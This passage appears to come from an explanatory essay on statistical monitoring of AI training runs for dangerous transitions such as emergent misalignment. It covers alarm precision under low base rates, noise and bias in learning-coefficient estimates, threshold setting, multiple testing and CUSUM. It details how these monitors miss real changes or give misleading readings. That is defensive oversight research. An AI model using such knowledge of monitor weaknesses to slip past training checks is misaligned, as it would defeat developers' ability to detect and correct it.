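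A monitor can therefore look very accurate in these experiments. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked how fine-tuning moved a model's internal activity along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints and labelled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the model's scored answers were misaligned. By that standard, 217 (46%) were dangerous. The monitor detected 213 of them and raised five false alarms, so 98% of its alarms were right.

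If only one checkpoint in 10,000 were dangerous, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.5%. The researchers chose most of their datasets to produce misalignment, so the 46% is weak evidence of how often developers would encounter the problem in practice.

A high base rate can also make a poor signal look useful. Nghiem and colleagues tested training loss as a signal. It missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and had a false-positive rate of 15.9%, yet 115 of its 155 alarms were true, a precision of 74%. If only one checkpoint in 10,000 were dangerous, its precision at the same error rates would be 0.03%. Because 46% of the checkpoints in this experiment were dangerous, an alarm that went off at random would have been right 46% of the time, so precision in a test means little unless the base rate is reported with it.

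A sudden internal change doesn't necessarily indicate danger, even where danger is common. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on risky data, then safe data, then risky data again. They measured how sharply the path of the added weights turned at each step. The measure spiked at step 200, but the spike didn't correspond to a change in the model's misalignment scores. If a signal is equally likely to spike during harmless and dangerous changes, its likelihood ratio is 1, and an alarm doesn't change the odds of danger.

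### Transitions that arrive together

Real transitions are connected, although the example treats its 10,000 as independent. Features may form at the same time, and one circuit may need another to exist first. The formula still holds, because the expected number of false alarms is the sum of each transition's chance of causing one, however the transitions are related. The connections do change how the alarms are distributed, and perhaps what should count as one alarm.

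Suppose the 10,000 transitions in the example arrive in 100 bursts of 100, and that within a burst either every harmless transition sets off the alarm or none does. The average is still about 100 false alarms per run, but about 37% of runs would have none, and most of the others would have 100 or more. An engineer would probably treat each burst as a single incident. One of the 100 bursts contains the dangerous transition, so the base rate per burst is 1%, and about half of the incidents would be real.

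This improvement depends on the harmless transitions in a burst behaving alike. If each had an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, 63% of the harmless bursts would include at least one false alarm, and fewer than 2% of the incidents would be real. Grouping also makes investigation harder, because the engineer must find one dangerous transition among 100.

False alarms did cluster in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues. All five came from runs that later crossed the 6% line, so they may have been early rather than wrong. Because the 468 checkpoints came from only 36 runs, the researchers resampled whole runs to estimate a 95% interval for the false-positive rate, which was 0.4% to 4.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the same sensitivity, precision would be between 0.2% and 2.4%. Counting by run leaves even more uncertainty, because the absence of false alarms in the 12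 runs that stayed below the line is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 22% per run.

The base rate may also vary during a run, for example when developers add new kinds of data. Suppose they believe there is a 90% chance that the one dangerous transition falls among the 1,000 transitions after a change in the data. With the monitor from the example, an alarm in that window has about an 8% chance of being right, compared with 0.1% at other times. The total number of false alarms stays the same, but developers know which alarms to investigate first.

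### When a precision of 1% is good enough

A monitor with a precision of 1% can be useful if checking an alarm takes little time. In the example, the monitor flags about 101 of 10,000 transitions, with a 99% chance that the dangerous one is among them. Running an hour-long automated test for each alarm would take about four days in total, whereas stopping the run for a day at each alarm would delay it by more than three months.

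Nghiem and colleagues describe their monitor as a lightweight "canary" that developers can use to decide when to run a resource-intensive behavioural evaluation. With a false-positive rate of 2%, developers would skip the evaluation on 98% of harmless checkpoints, even if nearly all the evaluations they did run found nothing.

The follow-up to an alarm must be able to tell true alarms from false ones. The National Research Council noted that doctors often screen patients with imperfect tests, but only occasionally for very rare conditions. In those rare cases, either the screening test is much more accurate than the polygraph or a better test exists for patients who screen positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up test. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies, a sensitive polygraph test would flag eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees, and only a detailed investigation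 could separate them. The Council's panel concluded that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they should investigate after a failed test and never act against the employee on the result alone.

Developers could also wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. To see why waiting might help, suppose that a second alarm in the example also has a likelihood ratio of 99 and that its errors are independent of the first alarm's. The two alarms together would raise the probability of danger to about 50%. Repeating the same measurement wouldn't provide such independent evidence if the first alarm came from a benign transition, because an accurate second reading would detect the same harmless change.

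### Drawing conclusions without knowing the base rate

The base rate for the training of the most capable models is unknown, partly because of the lack of labelled transitions. It also depends on how small a change the instruments can detect and on which changes count as dangerous. A developer who counts every increase in flattery as dangerous will have a much higher base rate than one who counts only the ability to help build a weapon. The polygraph panel had a similar difficulty with definitions, since leaks of classified information to unauthorised people are probably far more common than espionage.

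Examining past runs would provide only limited evidence of how rare dangerous transitions are. If none of 300 past transitions were dangerous, that would show only that the dangerous share is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 transitions, none of them dangerous. Even then, the result might not apply to a more capable model, which could acquire abilities that none of the earlier models had.

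It may still be possible to set rough bounds on the base rate. The polygraph panel noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents it had ever employed. Allowing for undetected and unreported cases, the panel judged that major security threats almost certainly made up far less than 1% of employees in US security agencies. It then published results for a wide range of base rates so that readers could apply their own assumptions. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) recommends a similar approach for computer security, because the likelihood of an attack is uncertain and can change while a detector is in use.

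Developers can report a training monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then work out which base rates would make its alarms useful. If the likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate) is 99, more than half of the alarms are true only if more than 1 in 100 transitions is dangerous. At least a tenth are true if the base rate is above about 1 in 900. As the base rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the share of alarms that are true falls from 9% to 0.1%. People who disagree about the base rate can all accept these calculations, and those who expect it to fall in the last range can agree that an alarm alone would rarely justify abandoning a run.

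A range is also more informative than a single best guess. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. Averaging over the two possibilities gives the first alarm a 9% chance of being true, although the monitor's actual precision is either 0.1% or 50%. Checking the first few alarms would help show which. If the precision were 50% and the alarms were independent, the chance of ten false alarms in a row would be about 1 in 1,000.

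## How much of a signal's movement is measurement noise?

How often noise alone sets off an alarm depends on the size of the measurement error, which varies with the signal and with how much computing power is used for each reading. For example, researchers can only estimate the LLC by sampling, and they have described in detail how the sampling goes wrong. In one experiment on small networks, noise made up more than three quarters of a closely related measure at one checkpoint and hid the point at which the measure changed direction.

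### What the estimate measures

If a checkpoint sits at a minimum of the loss, the volume of surrounding weights whose loss is within δ of that minimum is roughly proportional to δ^λ for small δ, where λ is the LLC. In the simplest case, each weight affects the loss separately. A weight that raises the loss quadratically adds ½ to λ, one that raises it by the fourth power adds ¼, and one that doesn't affect it adds nothing. So if a network has three weights, a, b and c, and its loss is a² + b⁴, its LLC is ½ + ¼ + 0 = ¾. A steeper curve with the same exponent adds the same amount, so 100a² also adds ½.

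For nearly all real networks, nobody can calculate the exact value. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the estimator that most later work uses:

λ̂ = nβ × (mean loss of sampled nearby weights − loss at the checkpoint).

Here n is the number of training examples and β, the *inverse temperature*, is normally 1/log n. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. If the true LLC is 100, the loss of the sampled weights is only 0.0014 nats above the checkpoint's, and an error of 0.001 nats in that difference shifts the estimate by 72.

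Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size, 100, for their language model. This lowers the factor to 21.7, so the same error shifts the estimate by only 0.02. But the sampling also reaches weights with a much higher loss, so the estimate describes a wider neighbourhood of the checkpoint.

### The random walk, step by step

SGLD supplies the nearby weights as follows.

1. **Start** at the checkpoint's weights, w*.
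2. **Draw a mini-batch**, a small random set of training examples, and compute its loss and gradient at the current weights w.
3. **Move** the weights by −(ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] plus a random kick with variance ε in every direction. The first term pulls the walk downhill. The second acts like a spring that pulls it back towards the checkpoint, and the *localization strength* γ sets how stiff the spring is. The *step size* ε scales the whole move.
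4. **Repeat** for hundreds or thousands of steps. One such walk is a *chain*. Researchers usually discard its early steps, the *burn-in*, because the chain hasn't yet settled into its typical range.
5. **Average** the recorded losses over the remaining steps and over several independent chains, then subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.

For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. For a smaller model that learned linear regression, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in their main experiments.

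### Mini-batch noise and unfinished chains

Mini-batches add noise in two ways. First, each gradient comes from a few examples instead of the whole dataset, which adds randomness to the walk that the theory doesn't account for. Second, researchers tend to save computing power by reusing the losses from those same batches as their readings, so the recorded loss fluctuates even when the weights barely move.

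*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) acknowledges that, because of the extra kicks, the method has no formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. The paper compares it with a slower method that uses the full dataset at every step. In a small network, with dataset sizes from 100 to 100,000, the two agreed almost exactly. The paper's estimates also matched theory in *deep linear networks* of up to 100 million weights. These networks only multiply matrices together, and mathematicians can calculate their learning coefficients. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and that even deep linear networks exceed it. Nobody has yet explained why the estimates are so accurate.

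Averaging reduces the noise in the readings. Suppose the loss of a batch typically varies by 0.05 nats around the true loss. Averaging 4,000 independent batches reduces this to 0.0008 nats, which shifts the estimate by about 0.02 when nβ is 21.7. But the checkpoint's own loss must be accurate too. Lau and colleagues compute it on the full dataset, while Hitchcock and Hoogland use a single batch. Under these assumptions, using a single batch would add a typical error of 1.1 to the estimate.

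Successive steps of a chain are also not independent, because each starts where the last one ended. If it takes about 100 steps for a chain's position to become independent of where it was, a chain that keeps 4,000 steps provides only about 40 independent readings, and ten such chains provide about 400. Hoogland and colleagues found a wide spread between the chains of their regression model, but when they repeated the whole estimate with different random numbers, the results had a standard deviation of only 4.2. If the errors at two neighbouring checkpoints were independent and normally distributed with that standard deviation, the two estimates would differ by more than 12 about one time in 20 even if the network had not changed.

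Averaging doesn't help if the chains haven't settled. If the step size is too small, they may not explore far enough, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the recorded loss can indicate a significant underestimate. A step size that is too large makes the chains overshoot, which inflates the estimate or makes it infinite. Cai (2026) tested the effect of step size in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, using the two-weight loss u²v², where the correct value for the chosen settings was about 0.43. With noiseless readings and a known minimum loss, changing only the step size moved the average estimate from 0.30 to 3.3.

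A constant bias would have little effect on measured changes, but the bias in LLC estimates can vary with the property that the LLC measures. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD in deep linear networks and found that its estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the minima with the smallest LLC. If a network moved from a typical minimum to one of these, and its true LLC fell from 100 to 80, a 10% underestimate at the second minimum would make the drop look like 28 instead of 20.

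A variant called RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, gave accurate results over a wider range of step sizes than ordinary SGLD, although its estimates were somewhat too high at the typical minima. In a four-layer language model, where nobody knows the true values, it produced consistent curves over training and ordinary SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the variant returned error values, whereas ordinary SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers "with no obvious warning sign".

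### Escaped chains and outdated settings

If the pull keeping a sampling chain near the checkpoint is too weak, the chain can escape into a region with lower loss. Suppose the checkpoint's loss is 3.00 and the chain's average is 2.90. With nβ at 21.7, the LLC estimate is 21.7 × (2.90 − 3.00), or about −2.2, but a true LLC can't be negative. A partial escape is harder to notice because it may lower the estimate without making it negative.

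Smaller steps or shorter chains make escape less likely, but the chain may then explore too little. A stiffer spring holds the chain in place, but if γ is too large, the spring overwhelms the effect of the loss and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss landscape.

Sampler settings that work in one case often fail in another. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the values its five experiments needed for numerical stability, and the step sizes differ by a factor of up to 300. Hoogland and colleagues tuned their settings on final checkpoints and checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge near the beginning. A developer monitoring a live run can't do this because the final checkpoint doesn't exist yet. Settings from an earlier, similar run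 may help, but the new run may take a different course.

Retuning partway through training could trigger an alarm, because a new step size or spring strength can shift the estimate even when the network is unchanged. To keep readings comparable, Lau and colleagues used the same settings throughout each set of experiments on an image classifier. Some chains diverged or gave negative estimates, and they removed these by hand. They report that such cases were too rare to change the curves. An automatic monitor would require a rule for failed chains, set before the run begins, that accounts for the possibility that chains might fail more often while the network is changing.

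### How a plain slope moves the estimate

The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but the loss is usually still falling when a checkpoint is saved. The error this causes is easiest to see on a loss surface with no curvature.

Let the loss near the checkpoint be a tilted plane, L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x, where x is the displacement from the checkpoint and g is the gradient. Once a chain has settled, the probability of finding it at x is proportional to

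exp(−nβ g·x − γ|x|²/2).

Completing the square turns this into a bell curve centred on x = −(nβ/γ)g. In other words, the chain slides downhill until the spring balances the slope. The average change in loss is g·x at that centre, or −(nβ/γ)|g|². Multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, the estimate is −4|g|², where g is the gradient. If the length of the gradient falls from 2 to 1 between two checkpoints, the estimate rises from −16 to −4. A monitor would record an increase in complexity, even though the surface is a plane at both checkpoints and only its slope has changed.

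A stiffer spring shrinks this error, but it shrinks the useful part of the reading too. When the spring dominates, Cai's formula for a surface with both slope and curvature gives approximately

λ̂ ≈ [nβC/2 − (nβ)²|g|²]/γ,

where C is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Increasing γ reduces both terms in the same proportion. What remains on level ground is a measure of curvature, which the true LLC ignores.

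The effect was large in five small networks that Cai trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The usual estimate of the LLC averaged −15,513 before training and −3,161 after the first *epoch* (one pass through the training data). It became positive only between epochs 8 and 9. The networks were learning during that time, but the negative estimates can't be accurate measurements of their LLC, because an LLC can't be negative.

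A cut in the learning rate later in training could have a similar effect, because it reduces the excess loss from jittering weights. If a chain slides to the bottom of the valley, its estimate is too low by nβ times that excess. If nβ is 21.7 and the cut removes 0.05 nats of excess loss, the estimate rises by about 1.1 even though the valley's shape hasn't changed.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not minima. They report stable estimates throughout training when the spring was stiff enough, and describe the method's success far from a minimum as surprising and unexplained. Their curves lined up with the formation of induction heads, so the estimates clearly contain useful information. But stability alone doesn't show that an estimate is close to the true LLC. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which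 applies the preconditioned method to agents that learn from rewards, notes that interpreting the estimate as the LLC makes sense near a local minimum.

### Measuring the noise by repeating readings at the same weights

Cai's method builds on Toru Imai's 2019 proposal to estimate the LLC as (nβ)² times the variance of the sampled losses, instead of using their mean. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so the method doesn't need the checkpoint's loss as a baseline. But mini-batch noise, which tends to cancel out in a mean, always adds to a variance.

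To separate the two, Cai evaluates the loss on N fresh mini-batches at each position along the chain. The weights are the same for all N readings, so any differences between them must be noise. The Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) subtracts that noise:

SIVE = (nβ)² × (variance of the average readings across positions − average variance within a position / N).

Suppose the average readings have a variance of 10 across positions, and single readings at one position have a variance of 512. If each average uses N = 64 readings, noise accounts for 512/64 = 8 of the 10, which leaves 2 for real differences in loss. The evaluation batches must be separate from those that steer the chain, so researchers can't save computing power by reusing the losses from the steering batches.

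On the simple loss u², the correct answer for the chosen settings was 0.554. The uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and SIVE gave 0.58. Cai then applied both to the five MNIST networks, using five sets of chains at every checkpoint. The next table gives the averages at three checkpoints.

| Epoch | Usual estimate, from the mean loss | Raw variance estimate | Part due to noise | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
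| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,699 (55.1%) | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 621 (77.5%) | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 331 (59.2%) | 228 |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the raw estimate fell in all five networks, by 242 on average. SIVE, which removes the noise, rose in all five, by 48 on average. The raw estimate fell only because the noise shrank by 290, more than cancelling the rise in SIVE. SIVE turned upward in every network between epochs 37 and 49. A monitor that checked the raw estimate for an upturn would have missed this, and one that checked for further decline would have detected only the shrinking noise.

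The five networks are small, with roughly 100,000 weights each, and share one design and one task. The 77.5% figure also depends on the method. When Cai varied how far the chains could move, the share at epoch 40 ranged from 62.5% to 88.2%. The figure doesn't apply to the curves of Hoogland and colleagues, which come from mean losses. The noise was large even though Cai averaged over 32,768 images at every step, more than half the training set.

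The turning point is not necessarily a structural transition either. It appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and roaming distance, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one setting. But when Cai subtracted the part of the loss that a straight slope would explain, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20. On a tilted plane, the variance method gives an error of +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, equal in size to the usual estimate's error but opposite in sign. SIVE removes the noise from mini-batch readings, but not the effects of the slope or a badly tuned chain.

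### What happens when every checkpoint uses the same random seed

A *random seed* determines the sequence of random numbers that a computer produces. Hoogland and colleagues reset the seed before estimating the LLC at each checkpoint, so every estimate used the same mini-batches and random kicks in the same order. They did this to smooth the curve. With different seeds, they showed that the curve kept its overall shape but was noisier, most noticeably towards the end of training.

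The smoothing works because neighbouring readings now share much of their error. If each reading has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors at two checkpoints have a correlation ρ, the error in the difference between them has standard deviation

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If the measurement error at each checkpoint has standard deviation σ, the error in the difference between two checkpoints has standard deviation 1.41σ when the errors are independent and 0.45σ when their correlation is 0.9. An alarm that responds to changes between neighbouring checkpoints will therefore be set off by chance less often when the errors are positively correlated.

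When a seed is reused, each reading still has an error of σ. If the chosen batches give a reading that is too high, they will probably do so at many checkpoints in a row, and the whole curve will be too high. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints won't correct this error. With independent seeds, the jaggedness of the curve gives a rough idea of the error, but reusing a seed removes that clue.

The shared error may also change when the network does. The same kick can raise the loss in one landscape and leave it unchanged in another, so the errors are likely to be least correlated across an abrupt change. Part of a sudden step in a smooth curve could therefore come from the seed. Researchers can check this by computing the whole curve several times, each with its own fixed seed. If a step of similar size appears in every curve, the seed is unlikely to be the cause.

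### Covariances from short windows

Sampling error also affects signals that don't use SGLD, such as the covariance of losses on a probe set, where a single dominant pattern is supposed to reveal a new circuit. Hennick and Corlouer track the eigenvalues of a matrix of this kind in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. Each eigenvalue measures the strength of one shared pattern.

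A dominant pattern can appear by chance in a short window. Suppose the losses on P inputs fluctuate independently with equal variance, and researchers record them over T steps. Every pattern is equally strong, but random matrix theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue of the measured covariance matrix will be about (1 + √(P/T))² times the true value. With 100 inputs and 25 steps, it will be about nine times the true value. With 10,000 steps, the ratio falls to about 1.21, but a window that long could blur a brief transition or delay the alarm.

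A threshold can allow for a fixed inflation. However, consecutive training steps are correlated, which makes the effective window shorter than T, and the correlation can change with the learning rate. A steady fall in all the losses also produces one dominant pattern, whether or not a new circuit is forming. Noise may not be a serious problem for every signal based on eigenvalues or similar quantities. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), which tracks gaps between neighbouring singular values in models with 51 million and 124 million weights, argues that noise is negligible in its setting.

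### What error bars cost

Repeating an estimate shows how much it varies by chance, but halving the typical error takes four times as many independent repeats. Lau and colleagues repeated their image-classifier experiments with five seeds, varying both the training run and the sampling, and plotted 95% confidence intervals. These intervals reflect only what differs between repeats, so if all five use the same unsuitable step size, their estimates can be close together and still wrong.

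Even a single curve can take a lot of computing power. Hoogland and colleagues report that estimating the LLC at all checkpoints of their two-layer language model, which has only about three million weights, took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The one-layer model took about 125 hours, and the regression model took up to 72 hours on ordinary processors. For additional runs of the two-layer model, they used fewer chains and needed about two hours per run on a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip. The two kinds of hardware aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the computing time goes into making the estimates more precise.

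Five repeats of the 200-hour curve would take 1,000 hours. Hoogland and colleagues found that computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the same procedure on a model with three billion weights might take 200,000 hours for one curve and a million for five. This crude extrapolation could be too high, because small models use graphics processors inefficiently and developers could measure fewer checkpoints, or too low, because larger models may need longer chains. When Lau and colleagues went from deep linear networks of about 1,000 weights to ones of about 100 million, they cut the step size to 1/25 of its value and ran chains five times as long.

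SIVE takes even more computation. For each checkpoint of each network, Cai ran five chains of 100,000 steps and evaluated 512 batches of 64 images at every step. That is 16.4 billion image evaluations per checkpoint, about 2,700 times as many as the network processed in its 100-epoch training run. Each evaluation takes less computation than a training step because it needs no gradient. Cai also notes that the evaluations during burn-in were unnecessary, though skipping them would save only 30%.

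Developers could take fewer measurements by repeating only the readings that cross the alarm threshold. Suppose they take one reading at each of 1,000 checkpoints, and ten cross the threshold. Taking nine more readings at each of those ten checkpoints adds 90 readings, compared with 9,000 for doing so at every checkpoint. This would expose many of the alarms caused by chance. It would miss a real change if noise had pushed the reading below the threshold, so developers would also have to repeat readings that fell just short of it.

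## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and on how rare danger is. If a miss is bad enough, a developer should accept a threshold at which nearly all alarms are false.

### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more dangerous transitions but also causes more false alarms. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate, with one point for each possible threshold. Both rates are zero when the threshold is too high for any reading to cross, and they rise as the threshold comes down until every case sets off the alarm. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gives a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. An uninformative signal has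 an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured the trade-off for an alarm meant to predict grokking in small models that learned modular addition. They recorded each model's probabilities for the correct answers on 100 fixed examples, and tested how well a simple linear rule could reproduce the changes in these probabilities over a short window. The warning signal was the rule's error, and the threshold was a multiple of each run's baseline error. Of the 17 test runs in the next table, five grokked.

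| Alarm goes off when the error exceeds | Grokking runs detected | False alarms in other runs | Median notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 × baseline, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 × baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.93, but no ROC curve through the table's three points could have an area above about 0.80. The difference probably comes from timing. AUROC doesn't depend on when an alarm goes off, whereas the researchers seem to count a detection in the table only if the alarm comes before the model groks. A developer who needs advance warning should therefore check the error rates at a specific threshold as well as the AUROC.

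### Weighing the costs

To choose a threshold, a developer has to put a cost on each kind of error. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss, and p the probability of danger given the current reading. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of pC_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice if

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

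If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should raise an alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 1,001.

Since Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, the same rule in terms of the reading's likelihood ratio is

likelihood ratio > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π,

where π is the base rate. If one transition in 10,000 is dangerous, the right-hand side is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. So an alarm is worthwhile if the reading is ten times as probable for a dangerous transition as for a benign one, even though about 999 out of 1,000 alarms at exactly that reading would be false.

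A simple example shows what this does over a whole run. The signal's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for benign transitions and on 2 for dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is then e^(2x − 2), which reaches 10 at x = 2.15. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 transitions, one of them dangerous, with losses in units of one false alarm.

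| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1,586 | 1,745 |
| 2 | 50% | 227 | 727 |
| 2.15 | 44% | 158 | 717 |
| 3 | 16% | 13 | 855 |
| No monitor | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |

The best threshold has a 44% chance of catching the one dangerous transition but produces 158 false alarms, so only about 0.3% of its alarms are true. A threshold of 3 would make alarms more trustworthy, but the greater chance of missing the dangerous transition would outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms. This approach doesn't depend on bell curves. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* states that a threshold on the likelihood ratio minimises the expected loss, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

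The cost rule needs the likelihood ratio for one particular reading, because the developer is deciding whether that reading deserves an alarm. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) notes that this ratio has long been confused with the ratio for all readings above a cut-off. In the paper's example of a diabetes test, a blood sugar of exactly 98 mg/dL is 2.68 times as likely in a patient with diabetes as in a healthy person, but a result of 98 *or more* is 12 times as likely. Suppose the developer in the monitoring example used the ratio for all readings above the cut-off, and set the threshold where sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate equals 10. The threshold would be about 1.48, and the total cost would be 996, almost the same as with no monitor.

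Default thresholds also imply a cost ratio, even if nobody has chosen one. A common default in medicine maximises Youden's index, which is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that the implied cost ratio depends on how common the disease is, and recommends that researchers state their costs. In the example, maximising Youden's index gives a threshold of 1, which is the best choice only if a miss costs 9,999 times as much as a false alarm. At a cost ratio of 1,000, using that threshold is worse than having no monitor.

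The costs should reflect what an alarm changes. If investigators would recognise only half of the dangers behind true alarms, an alarm prevents only half of the expected harm. C_miss should then be half as large, which raises the required likelihood ratio to 20. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* explains how to avoid economically incoherent costs.

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous transitions, and the harm from missing one may be just as uncertain. However, two developers can disagree about both and still choose the same threshold. If one requires a likelihood ratio of about 10, another who believes that dangerous transitions are ten times rarer but that missing one is ten times worse will require about the same ratio.

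### Many readings, many chances for a false alarm

Developers rarely know the distribution of readings for dangerous transitions, so they may look for readings that would be unusual if nothing had changed. A common choice is the *three-sigma rule*, which raises an alarm if a reading is more than three standard deviations from its expected value in either direction. With Gaussian noise, this happens by chance in 0.27% of readings.

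If a developer checks 200 checkpoints and the errors are independent, the expected number of false crossings is 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9973²⁰⁰, or 42%. If the developer monitors 1,000 components of the network, such as attention heads, at each checkpoint, the expected number rises to 540.

One remedy is to control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false detection among all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable probability by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance at 5% over 200 readings, each reading can have only a 0.025% chance of a false alarm, which requires a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations. For 200,000 readings, the threshold is 5.2. Higher thresholds make real changes harder to detect. A change that shifts one reading by four standard deviations has an 84% chance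 of crossing the three-sigma threshold, but only a 63% chance of crossing the 3.7 threshold and a 12% chance of crossing the 5.2 threshold.

A less strict remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of detections that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The developer chooses an acceptable false discovery rate q and computes a p-value for each of m tests, which is the probability that noise alone would give a reading at least as extreme. The developer then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the tests with the k smallest p-values.

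Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 components at one checkpoint and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. If 20 components have p-values below 0.002, the procedure flags all of them, because 20 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.002. With the Bonferroni correction at 10%, each component would need a p-value below 0.0001. The procedure suits transitions that involve many components at once, because strong evidence in some components makes the others easier to flag.

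The p-values measure how surprising the readings would be if nothing had changed, so any real change counts as a "true discovery". At a false discovery rate of 10%, on average at least 18 of the 20 flagged components would have really changed, but all of those changes could be harmless.

These corrections also assume that the developer knows in advance how many tests there will be. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, consider monitoring that continues until someone decides to stop. If nothing ever changes but noise is bound to cause an alarm eventually, a developer who stops at the first alarm will report only false detections. Both error rates are then 100%, even if the first false alarm comes after 10,000 readings on average.

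One proposal is to limit the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. If a developer expects to monitor for up to 1,000 checkpoints and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001 per checkpoint. This limit also guarantees that, when nothing changes, the first alarm comes after at least 10,000 checkpoints on average.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

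The three-sigma rule judges each reading separately, so it can overlook a small shift that persists over many readings. *CUSUM* (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from industrial quality control, adds up the evidence instead. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give its update rule as

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)]), starting from W₀ = 0.

Here xₙ is the latest reading, f₀ is the distribution of readings before the change, and f₁ is the distribution after it. The running total W rises when a reading fits f₁ better than f₀ and falls when it fits f₀ better. W can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay detection of a later change. The alarm goes off when W exceeds a threshold b.

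If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the change raises the average from 0 to 1, the logarithm simplifies to xₙ − ½. Starting from W = 0, the readings 0.3, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 would give W values of 0, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.2. None of these readings would set off a three-sigma alarm.

The threshold, b, determines the *average run length*, the average number of readings before a false alarm if nothing ever changes. According to Halme and Koivunen, the average run length is at least e^b. The developer can therefore guarantee an average of at least 10,000 readings before a false alarm by setting b to log 10,000, or about 9.2.

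A higher threshold also delays true alarms. After the change, each reading adds an average of I to the total, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distributions before and after the change differ. The total therefore takes roughly b / I readings to reach the threshold. For Gaussian noise and a shift of μ standard deviations, I = μ²/2. With b = 9.2, CUSUM takes about 18 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation and about 74 to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. Making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising b by 2.3, which adds about 5 readings to the delay for the larger shift and 18 for the smaller one.

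Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which starts at reading 500 and is invisible to the eye. CUSUM detected it after 60 readings with the threshold set at b = 2. Lowering b to 1 would have made it respond faster, but noise then set off a false alarm at reading 112.

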